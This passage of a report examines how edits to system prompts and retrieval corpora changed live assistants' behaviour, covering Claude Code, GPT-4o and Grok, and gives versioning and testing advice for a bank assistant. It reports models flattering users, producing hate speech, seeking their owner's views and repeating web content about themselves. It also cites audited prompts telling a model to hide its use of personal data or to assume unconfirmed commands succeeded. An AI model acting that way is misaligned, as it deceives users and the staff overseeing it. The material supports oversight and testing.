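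Tran and colleagues describe tools that estimate which passage caused a particular answer, which helps when the model's input includes many passages. They note that these tools mostly diagnose failures after they happen.

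## What happened when prompts and retrieved content changed on live systems

Researchers ran those attacks on systems they had set up for testing. Companies have also traced several failures of live assistants to a few lines of text that reached the model, and some of that text had passed the companies' tests. These incidents show how a harmful change gets past real checks, which a laboratory experiment can't show. They are weaker evidence about causes because a company often changes several things in the same month.

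### A length limit in Claude Code

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026 after a month of investigating complaints. Claude Code is a tool for programmers in which a Claude model writes, runs and corrects software over many steps. Anthropic was preparing it for a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The extra text helped with hard problems but used more tokens, so staff tried several ways to shorten the model's output. One was a new line in the system prompt that limited text between the model's actions to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

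Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, and none of the evaluations it ran showed a decline. It released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a broader set of evaluations. On one of these, the length limit lowered results by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

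Removing a line leaves the weights and the rest of the prompt as they were, so this test isolates the length limit as the cause of the drop. Published research on prompts has little like it, but it is still a single figure. Anthropic did not publish how many evaluations it ran, and the more it ran, the more likely one of them was to show a drop by chance. If each of 20 evaluations had a 5% chance of a false drop, the probability of at least one would be

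1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

The same drop appeared with two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The first round of tests could have missed an effect of this size. On 200 programming tasks, three percentage points is six tasks, and a model whose work varies slightly between runs can lose six by chance. The first evaluations may also have covered tasks that the limit didn't harm.

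Anthropic wrote the line because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but the same prompt also went to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which didn't need the edit. A bank could make the same mistake if it tunes its prompt for a new model while some customers are still using the old one.

### Two other changes in the same weeks

The length limit can't explain most of the complaints, because they began in early March. Anthropic traced the earlier ones to two changes that involved neither the weights nor the wording of the system prompt.

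On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model thinks, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. The tests had therefore detected the effect, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Most people kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

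The other change affected the model's earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation as a record of why the model took each step. On March 26, Anthropic released an update to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less of this record, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

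The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and staff using the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10. The company later ran its automatic reviewer on the faulty code again, this time with all the relevant code available. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6.

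This bug suggests that a review should also cover the software that combines the system prompt with the user's files. The model would have received the wrong text even if the weights, the prompt and the files were all as approved. A bank that controls its prompt file and document folder, but not the software that combines them, would have no check on this kind of change.

The three changes affected different users on different dates, so they looked like a general decline with no pattern. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first. Nobody outside the company can say how many complaints each change caused, and the 3% figure applies only to the length limit.

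Anthropic then promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It had also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Edits meant for one model would apply only to that model, and any change that might make the model less capable would go through a trial period and reach users gradually. More staff would use the same version as the public. These measures come close to the testing a company would give a new model, and Anthropic adopted them after a line of about 25 words had caused a measurable loss.

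### A change to the weights that also passed its tests

Companies miss faults in new weights too. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial when staff assessed them separately. The training teaches a model to produce answers that score well on a set of reward signals. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

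OpenAI tested the update more thoroughly than most companies would test a prompt. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But none of the evaluations required for release measured flattery. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were positive, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

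The Claude Code and GPT-4o failures both passed testing because the tests measured other things. This weakens the case for simply applying a company's model validation process to its prompts. If the bank has no test for whether an answer leaves out the free fourteen-day closure, the March edit will pass however formal the process is. The GPT-4o case provides less evidence about outside reviewers, because the testers who had doubts were OpenAI's own staff.

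The repair also shows that a prompt can be changed faster than weights. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. It began restoring the old weights on Monday, which took about 24 hours. An emergency prompt edit is useful because it is fast, but staff have very little time to test it. A bank that requires approval for every prompt change needs a separate rule for emergencies, and should test the edit properly afterwards.

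### How unapproved text reached Grok

The harmful changes at Anthropic and OpenAI went through the usual process, but two at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bypassed it. xAI runs Grok as a chat assistant and as a bot that replies to posts on the social network X.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). The company removed the instruction after people pointed it out.

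Euronews (2025) confirmed the removal and gave some indication of its effect. While the instruction was in place, a user asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. Grok replied that it lacked the data to be definitive but that Musk was "a notable contender". After the removal, it named Musk without qualification. One question is suggestive at best, but the answer changed in the expected direction. The edit also changed which search results the model was supposed to use without altering any document, so a review of the documents would not have found it.

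Three months later, someone changed the prompt again. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) quotes an xAI statement that dates the unauthorised change, made to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok's replies began to turn towards claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI had a review process for prompt changes by then, but whoever made this one got around it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the remedies xAI promised. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour team to watch for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

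The next failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when xAI updated code that the Grok bot on X depended on. The update brought back old instructions that the company had stopped using. By the next day, Grok was praising Hitler, posting antisemitic replies and calling itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

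To find the cause, xAI removed and varied instructions, much as Anthropic later did, and blamed three of them. One described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another asked it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third asked it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI said these instructions led Grok to agree with whatever came earlier in a thread, including hate speech. Those earlier posts work much like an open corpus, because outsiders write them. An instruction to match a post's tone is harmless when the post is friendly. The harm came from the instruction and the posts together, so a reviewer reading the instruction alone might well have approved it.

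Accounts differ on which instructions mattered most. xAI had also been editing the current prompt that month. Fortune (2025) reported on July 8 that new instructions told Grok to assume some information in the media was biased. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* links the Hitler posts to another recent instruction, which told Grok to be "politically incorrect". Both explanations place the cause in the prompt rather than the weights. Unlike Anthropic, xAI gave no figure for the effect of any line, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

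The July failure was also the first serious test of the remedies from May. The old instructions returned through a code update, which a rule about who may edit the prompt would not necessarily cover. Monitoring was also slow. By xAI's account, staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8, but the bot stayed on until about three in the afternoon. The public record of prompts was incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison wrote that he could not find the line about political correctness in the published history. He noted that xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand and urged it to automate this.

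Since then, xAI seems to have stopped publishing changes to its prompts. It last updated its collection of Grok prompts on GitHub on November 18, 2025, although it was still updating other projects there in September 2026. The prompts may have stayed the same for those ten months, but this is less likely because xAI changed them several times in July 2025 alone. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of June 2026 lists system prompts among the company's safeguards against misuse but contains no promise to publish them (xAI, 2026). The events that may lead xAI to re-evaluate a model include a model update, a serious incident and a new use that materially increases risk. Edits to the system prompt aren't on the list, though a broader item about material changes to the basis of xAI's risk assessment could cover them.

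### Replaying old prompts

Outsiders can sometimes test a company's prompts. xAI had published earlier versions of Grok's prompts, so New York Times reporters could rerun them on the model. They used Grok's API, which lets other software call the model directly, to ask 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. If the model behind the API stayed the same, differences between the answers came from the prompts or from chance.

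In one example from The Decoder's account, the reporters asked Grok whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the July 6 prompt, which asked for politically incorrect answers, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. The reporters also tested a version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions, which gave much more neutral answers.

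By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Of the 41 answers, at least 21 therefore moved right and about 14 moved left, so an average score would have hidden much of the change.

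Some of those answers would probably have changed even if the reporters had run the same prompt twice. The replay could cover only the prompts xAI had published, which did not include the line Willison looked for. The bot on X also reads posts and search results, which can change its answers. The result is good evidence that xAI's published edits changed Grok's political answers, but it doesn't show exactly what people on X saw.

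### Shifts that nobody announced

When a company doesn't say what it changed, outsiders can show that an assistant's behaviour shifted but usually not why. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked four families of models to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement moved from accepted ideas about evolution to the claim, which biologists reject, that migration erodes the genetic interests of ethnic groups. They tested Grok through its website and the API.

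| Dates | Model | Average score on the website | Average score through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 to November 3, 2025 | Grok 4 | 33.2 | 24.8 |
| November 8 to 11, 2025 | Grok 4 | 71.0 | 24.8 |
| November 23 to 24, 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| February 14 to 15, 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.5 | 75.0 |

At first, the website's scores ranged from 10 to 92. Less than two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75, although no version change had been announced. The API average did not change. The models gave sensible scores throughout on two control statements, one well established and one long refuted, so Grok had not become more likely to accept biological claims in general.

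A new system prompt is an obvious possible cause of the jump. On November 7, Musk shared a post that cited sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's prompts. Scarso and colleagues say they do not know the cause, and a change of model is a strong rival explanation. xAI disclosed in *Grok 4.1* (2025) that between November 1 and 14 it had quietly sent a growing share of live traffic to early versions of its next model. When Scarso and colleagues later tested Grok 4.1 Fast through the API, it gave the statement 74.8, close to the website's new score. The existing Grok 4 Fast gave it 70. Switching website users to either model could therefore have produced the jump without any edit to the prompt. A gradual switch should have produced a mixture of high and low scores for a while, but the researchers used only two accounts per model, and xAI may already have moved both.

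The February result is harder to explain by a change of model, because the API and the website used the same model name. Grok still rated the statement 75 through the API, but on the website it gave 0 in 13 of 15 runs, and 40 and 42 in the other two. Something other than the named version caused the difference. It could have been the prompt, a filter, a setting or an undisclosed variant of the model.

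Claude Opus 4.1 also behaved differently on the two interfaces, refusing to rate the statement in all 15 runs on Anthropic's website but rating it 25 every time through the API. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic's published system prompts apply to its website and mobile apps but not to the API. The website's prompt is therefore a plausible cause of the refusals, although nobody has tested this by adding it to an API request. The difference is a reason for a bank to test its assistant through the same channel its customers use.

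In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, independent researcher Vasilyev (2026) found a sharper break in a European chatbot. Twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to judge 40 actions by American presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms. The chatbots scored each action from −5 to +5 for its long-term effect on the country, gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and wrote a short comment. Repeating the questions shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

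On September 27, Mistral moved the account to a new interface. The main visible sign was a new name for the private chat mode. A day later, a separate option for longer thinking disappeared.

| Mistral's judgments of presidential actions | Before September 27 | From September 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of score, ignoring plus or minus | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Average confidence | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Average comment length, in characters | 30.8 | 89.5 |
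| Difference between two runs on the same day | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Distance from the other chatbots' average score | 0.85 | 0.51 |

On every day after the move, confidence, comment length and distance from the other chatbots were all outside their ranges from before the move, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the old interface used Mistral's Magistral reasoning models, and Mistral doesn't name the model behind the new one. The move may have changed the weights, system prompt and tools all at once. The results are therefore strong evidence that a user can receive different judgments from a service with the same name, but they show almost nothing about the effect of prompts alone.

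Vasilyev found two more shifts that month. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 instead of January as the end of its training data, and on the same days it wrote longer comments and rated the reforms differently. In the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 gave unusually neutral judgments on five days. Vasilyev found only one published prompt for Opus 5, dated July 24, so no documented edit can explain the episode. The cause remains unknown. The published prompts make a prompt change less likely, but they don't rule it out because they can be incomplete. The Future of Life Institute notes, for example, that Anthropic's version leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools.

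### Search results that changed an assistant's answers

Retrieved content also caused problems in two live cases involving Grok. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, people asked it for its surname. It has none, so it searched the internet, found a viral meme about the bot calling itself MechaHitler, and gave that as its surname. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and describes the fix.

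The failure a week earlier had prompted the posts about MechaHitler. xAI had removed the old instructions from the bot's prompt, but it could not remove the jokes and news reports from the web, where the next model found them. Undoing a bad prompt is therefore not always enough when an assistant searches an open corpus, because the corpus may now contain its earlier answers. The same could happen inside a bank if staff paste the assistant's answers into a wiki that it searches. The assistant could then repeat a wrong charge even after the bank had corrected the fee schedule it came from.

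The second case involved genuine documents. When asked for a one-word opinion on a contested subject, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas, and his stance appeared as a source in its reasoning log. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports similar searches for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none for a question about the best type of mango. The system prompt did not tell Grok to consult Musk's views. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said.

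A reviewer could have read the whole prompt and every one of those posts without finding a fault, because the problem lay in the search the model wrote. Checking the passages retrieved for a list of test questions would not be enough, since a model that writes its own searches may look for something that isn't in the question. The bank would need to log and test those searches too.

xAI repaired both faults by editing the prompt. It told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and to avoid searching for them. It later extended that instruction to cover cases where a user asks for such a search. A deployer that can't remove a bad document from an open corpus has few other quick remedies, but each new instruction is another prompt change that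 could have side effects.

The unusual name and the logged searches are good evidence of which material influenced Grok's answers in these two cases. The scale is poorly documented because xAI did not publish how many answers were affected or how well its edits worked. It also did not say whether anyone had planted the meme or the posts to manipulate Grok. The cases therefore confirm that retrieved text can mislead a live assistant, but they don't show how often the deliberate attacks tested in laboratories would succeed against one.

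### Failures that nobody reports

The public record can't show how often a change to a prompt or a document causes harm. Suppose companies make *n* changes, a share *h* of them is harmful, and a share *v* of the harmful ones becomes public. The expected number of public incidents is

*n* × *h* × *v*

Outsiders can't tell from public incidents how often changes cause harm, because they don't know how many changes companies make or how many failures stay hidden. If 1,000 changes led to five public incidents, for example, perhaps 0.5% of changes are harmful and every case becomes public, or perhaps 10% are harmful and one in twenty cases does.

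The failures that become public are unusual. People can notice a chatbot praising Hitler without a statistical test. A person working on a single task wouldn't notice a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic found such a drop only because other faults had already set off an investigation. Vasilyev found his three shifts because he had been asking the same questions every day, and he warns that he may have missed smaller ones.

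Openness also affects whose failures people hear about. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight AI companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading models. Users discovered Grok's February instruction because they could read it. A similar line in a secret prompt might never be discovered, so the number of known incidents at xAI doesn't show that its controls were worse than other companies'.

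The explanations come mostly from the companies themselves, and blaming an employee or old code does them less damage than admitting a fault in the model or a deliberate policy. Anthropic and OpenAI both described tests that had failed, which is more embarrassing and so somewhat more believable, but outsiders can't check their figures either.

Incidents are poor evidence of whether review works, because nobody reports the bad edits that a reviewer stopped. They also can't show whether prompt edits cause more trouble than new models, because companies usually announce a new model and thousands of people immediately compare it with the old one, while a prompt edit may go unnoticed.

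A harmful change to a bank's assistant would probably leave even less evidence than one to these chatbots, because the assistant has fewer users, they don't post its answers on social media, and a customer who hears the wrong early-closure charge has little reason to doubt it. But the bank has records that outsiders lack. If it keeps every version of its prompt and corpus, it can run the same sample of customers' questions through the versions before and after each change, have someone mark the answers, and count the harmful changes that drew no complaint.

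## How organisations manage prompts and document collections today

To understand how and why a prompt changed, a bank needs the old version and a record of the reason for the change. Studies of public software projects suggest that developers usually keep old prompts, because their tools do so automatically, but rarely record why they changed them. Much less is known about what companies do internally, especially how they control the documents their assistants search.

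### Prompt edits in public projects

In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) were the first to study how developers change prompts over time. They traced every version, up to August 2024, of the files containing prompts in Python projects on GitHub that had at least ten contributors and six months of activity. They found 1,262 prompt changes in 243 projects. The study is best read as a baseline, since it predates most of today's agents.

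Developers attach a short message to each change they save. Only 204 of the 931 messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts". The other 62, about 7% of all messages, explained what had changed or why. The developers may have discussed an edit elsewhere, so a missing explanation doesn't prove that nobody reviewed it, but it makes a later investigation harder. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) reports that developers want to know why a prompt was changed and whether the change unexpectedly made the behaviour worse.

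About a third of the edits rephrased, reformatted, corrected or rearranged a prompt without changing its instructions. Experiments on prompt sensitivity use the same kind of edit, and a developer who has only tidied the wording has little reason to test the change.

Some edits made a prompt contradict itself. One prompt asked for chapters of a meaningful length and later added "Keep it short!" Another edit told the model to write code 150 lines at a time but left in a closing request for the next 400 lines. A language model flagged 205 changes as possible contradictions, and two of the researchers read them and confirmed 15, or 1.2% of all changes. The true share may be higher because they didn't read the changes that the model had passed. Even a rate this low adds up. If a bank edited its prompt once a week and each edit carried the same risk, the chance of at least one contradiction in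 a year would be

1 − (1 − 15/1,262)<sup>52</sup> ≈ 46%

The 190 false alarms are also a reason to be cautious about automatic checks. Patsakis and colleagues found language asking for both brevity and thoroughness in 286 prompts, but given the false alarms, probably few of those prompts contradict themselves.

Tafreshipour and colleagues also tested whether prompt edits had the intended effect. Of 101 projects with documented prompt changes, only seven had test cases or example inputs that the researchers could run. The model's answers changed as intended in four of these projects and stayed the same in two. In the seventh, the model added content that nobody had asked for. Seven projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, but an outsider could not have checked the edits in the other 94 this way.

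### What developers test instead

Later studies suggest that developers still rarely test prompts. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests in 439 applications built around AI agents and in 39 frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build them. Only about 1% of the tests involved prompts. More than 70% covered tools and workflows, which are easier to test because they give the same output every time.

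More than 1% of projects may test their prompts, because a project with hundreds of tests may need only a few for its prompt. The study counted unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and a team may keep its test questions for the whole assistant elsewhere. Still, a developer relying on the tests in these projects would usually get no warning of a harmful prompt edit.

Tests of the surrounding code are also weak. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) measured how well tests cover an agent's harness, the software that passes text to the model and acts on its output. On average, the tests ran less than half of the code. The researchers also planted bugs in the parts that depend on the model's output, and the existing tests caught only 33.6% of them. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning was in similar software, and tests missed it too.

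Developers put more effort into stopping an agent from doing damage. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the code, tests and documentation of 157 popular open-source agents. In 152 of them, the agent could take similar actions by several routes, such as a command line and a browser. Of those 152, 142 could require approval or authorisation for actions, and 106 could confine the agent to a restricted environment. But few projects tested what happened when an agent received hostile input or when an error spread through several steps.

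Having a person approve actions in advance does little for an assistant like the bank's, because its most likely mistake is a wrong answer, which involves no later action to stop. The bank therefore has to catch the fault before customers start asking the assistant questions. Many of these open-source agents write code or control a computer, and volunteers maintain some of them. A bank may well have stricter procedures, but it rarely lets outsiders examine them.

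### Twenty-seven young companies

The best available figures from inside companies come from a survey in *AlphaEval* (2026). The researchers invited 50 AI product companies connected with a startup accelerator, and 27 answered between December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers asked whether, after each model update or prompt change, the companies were confident that the new version was better. Seven had high confidence, 17 had low confidence, two had none, and one did not yet make frequent updates.

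Their testing arrangements help explain this. Seven companies had no explicit criteria for judging their product, and nine relied on a small set of examples that people checked by hand. Only three had a structured set of test cases with automated marking, although six others compared versions using feedback from live use. In 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task. Five had dedicated testers, and three waited for users to report problems.

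So in most of these companies, the people who test a change probably belong to the team that made it. But the question covered model updates and prompt changes together, so the survey can't show that prompts get less scrutiny. In a company with no evaluation criteria, a new model may go live with as little review as a new sentence in the prompt. The contrast between a carefully approved model and a loosely controlled prompt fits large regulated firms better than startups, and it doesn't always hold even in those firms.

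### Banks that validated and banks that didn't

Many banks introduced AI assistants without validating the model or anything else. According to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a commentary in the trade publication Risk.net, most banks classified Microsoft's Copilot and similar assistants as productivity tools. The 2011 guidance on model risk applied only to models, so banks could skip validation and give the tools to staff quickly. At least two large banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, did validate generative AI by default before regulators withdrew that guidance in April 2026.

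The banks that skipped validation had an argument for doing so besides their deadline. An AI head at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model such as the one behind Copilot. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, accepts that such models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense, but proposes that banks also classify each application built on one as a model and validate it before use. This is more manageable because a bank can test whether its savings assistant gives the right early-closure charge, whereas nobody can test everything a general-purpose model might be asked.

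Sharma also proposes that a person check the output, which he considers the most important control, and that staff use a library of approved and validated prompts. These prompts are probably requests that employees send to an assistant, though the same idea would suit a system prompt. He bases the proposal on tests but has kept the results confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well it worked.

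When a bank uses Copilot, Microsoft controls the system prompt and may change it without the bank noticing. It isn't publicly known whether Bank of America or Goldman Sachs repeats its validation after such a change, or whether the validation covers the documents that an assistant searches.

### Published and leaked prompts

Outsiders who want to check a company's system prompt usually have to rely on leaked copies. Anthropic has published system prompts, so Patsakis and colleagues could compare five of them with leaked versions for the same models.

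| Average of five Claude prompts | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share about safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Share about tools and procedures | 17.1% | 57.2% |

The leaked prompts seem to contain at least as much text about safety as the published ones, though it makes up a much smaller share of the whole. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1,100 words on safety in a published prompt and 1,800 in a leaked one. Leaked prompts contain some 17,000 more words than published ones, mostly about tools. A person who compares the published versions of a Claude prompt will therefore miss any edit to this additional text.

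Four of the leaked files contained between 76% and 94% of the published text's five-word sequences, which is good evidence that they are largely genuine. The fifth, for Sonnet 4.6, contained only 38%, perhaps because the leaked copy is inaccurate or was captured on a different date. The percentages for safety and tools are even rougher, because the labels from the program that sorted the text matched the reference labels for only 35 of 48 sample passages.

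Leaked files are even less reliable as a record of changes. In nine published prompts for Claude's Opus models, each new version added or removed 1,424 words on average and was 585 words longer than the last. A series of leaked Claude prompts changed by 15,049 words between successive versions. Patsakis and colleagues sensibly attribute the difference to the leaked record rather than to Anthropic's editing, but tool descriptions may also change more than the published text does, and nobody outside Anthropic can separate the two effects.

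The leaked prompts also give an idea of how much upkeep a long prompt needs. The prompt for Anthropic's Cowork agent has 34,900 words and 922 references that could become outdated. Many are repeats, and its 753 mentions of models involve only 15 different names. Someone assigned to check those 15 names could do it in a few minutes.

### An audit of 88 products

Companies may also write instructions that work against users. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, looked for these in leaked or published prompts from 88 commercial products. They judged instructions on eight subjects, including honesty, privacy and manipulation. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed labels, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decisions, counting an instruction as problematic only if all three agreed. This produced 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones, though the abstract gives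 a higher total of 3,249 instructions.

All but one product had at least one protective instruction, though only 21 had one for each of the eight subjects. Thirty-four products had at least one problematic instruction. One prompt told the model to use personal information in its answers without revealing that it was doing so. Another told the model to assume that a command had worked if the expected output didn't appear. The experts set aside another 29 borderline instructions, such as one telling an assistant never to suggest ending the conversation.

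Lin and colleagues conclude that prompts are becoming more protective, since the average number of protective labels per product rose from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 in late 2025. But the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000 over the same period, so the number of protective labels per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to 1.3. The audit covered the text of the prompts and didn't test the products, so neither count measures how well a product protects people. A model may refuse dangerous requests without being instructed to, or ignore an instruction it has.

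It found a fault that an ordinary regression test would miss. If an author wants the assistant to hide its use of personal data, and the assistant hides it, the author's test will pass. Finding the fault requires someone to question the instruction itself.

### What users want to know

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, showed 109 people examples of real system prompts and asked how much they wanted to see and control. Most (89%) favoured some transparency, though 73% accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks. While 27% wanted the full text, 23% preferred a summary. Most (79%) also wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it without restrictions.

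The more relevant finding for a bank is that 55% wanted information about the prompt when the system is updated. A notice that the assistant now gives shorter answers would partly meet that wish without revealing the full prompt.

Lin and colleagues cite this survey as showing that nearly 90% of users demand greater transparency, which is more than it can support. The sample was small, all the participants had just read an explanation of system prompts, and 44% used AI at least once a day. People who rarely think about how an assistant works may care less about transparency. The results also don't show whether users want prompts tested before release, as well as being able to read them.

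### Document collections

Researchers have studied how organisations manage document collections much less than how they manage prompts. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025), the closest thing to a survey, reports interviews with practitioners about what their companies require. Data protection, security and quality mattered most, while bias, cost and scalability usually mattered less. These are aims, however, and there seem to be no figures on how many companies approve documents before an assistant can retrieve them, keep old versions or assign each document an owner.

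*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes an assistant that searches help articles, learning material and product documentation. At each refresh, software prepares the content and saves it as a dated snapshot. The assistant searches only the latest snapshot, but LinkedIn keeps the earlier ones so staff can reconstruct what the assistant could have retrieved on a given day. The search results also include each document's source for later checking.

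This would help the bank investigate a wrong answer about a charge, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent one. If a colleague left the old fee schedule in the source folder, the next snapshot would contain both schedules. LinkedIn's own engineers wrote this account, and companies with careless practices have little reason to describe them publicly.

*ContextNest* (2026) points out that the standard retrieval method has no built-in way to record who wrote a document, detect tampering or show which version influenced an answer. Companies can add these features, and the paper proposes a system for doing so, which gives its authors a reason to stress the gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes similar gaps in vector databases, which store documents in the form that a retriever searches. Several early releases of these databases didn't require a password or other proof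 of identity.

Standard retrieval benchmarks use document collections that never change, so they can't test what happens when someone replaces or deletes a document, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information over time. The survey cites a 2026 study in which Yadav, who was proposing a remedy, reported that standard retrieval returned outdated facts 15% to 40% of the time when the underlying knowledge was changing. A company's rate will depend on how often its documents change and whether anyone removes the old ones.

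Deleting a document may not be enough either, because its contents can survive in saved prompts and summaries.

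## How to version, test and release a changed prompt or corpus

When a customer complains that the assistant quoted the wrong early-closure charge, the bank has to find out what produced the answer. The old fee schedule may still have been in the index, or the charge may have come from a saved summary of a deleted document. Staff can't tell which without a record of the system as it stood when the customer asked. With such records, the bank can treat a prompt or corpus much as software teams treat code, testing each change, releasing it gradually and going back to the old version if necessary.

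### Recording the whole configuration

Dingler counts everything that determines the model's input as part of the prompt, including templates, examples and the code that retrieves and formats passages. The prompt also includes the model's identity and sampling settings, so changing any of these creates a new version. The bank can apply the same rule to its whole assistant.

| Component | What to record |
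|---|---|
| Model | The vendor's exact version name, plus the date in case the vendor changes the model without renaming it |
| System prompt | The full text |
| Corpus | A dated snapshot that nobody can edit |
| Retriever | Embedding model, chunk size, search method, reranker and number of passages |
| Settings | Randomness of the output, maximum length and similar options |
| Surrounding software | The version of the code that assembles the model's input |

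Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from each of these records, and changing even one character changes the hash. The bank then gives each combination of hashes an identifier, such as "savings-214", and records the current identifier with every answer in its log. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends also saving the conversation and any results from the model's tools, so that developers can replay a failure. For a retrieval system, the log should list the passages the model received, in order. Because these logs contain customers' words, the bank has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

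Repeating a search requires more than a copy of the documents. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes chunking, embedding and indexing as closely linked steps, and changing any of them can alter the results. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025), Wang and Tallent searched the same 5,000 documents with three embedding models. For a typical question, any two of the models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results.

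Even a perfect record doesn't guarantee that a rerun will give the same answer. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same test on a Llama model twice, and 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can cause this even when the model always picks the most probable token. The bank should therefore store the original answer as well as the means of regenerating it.

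### Sorting edits by possible harm

The bank should ask which answers an edit could affect and what would happen if those answers were wrong, because the edit's length doesn't show how much harm it could do.

| Edit | What could go wrong | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction in a help article | Very little | Automatic checks |
| New charge in the fee schedule | Everyone who asks about the charge gets a wrong figure | All fee questions, plus a comparison with the official tariff |
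| Two-sentence limit in the system prompt | Any answer may lose an important condition | Full regression test, then gradual release |
| New refusal rule or new model version | The assistant may help with harmful requests or turn away legitimate customers | Full regression test with extra safe and unsafe requests, then gradual release |

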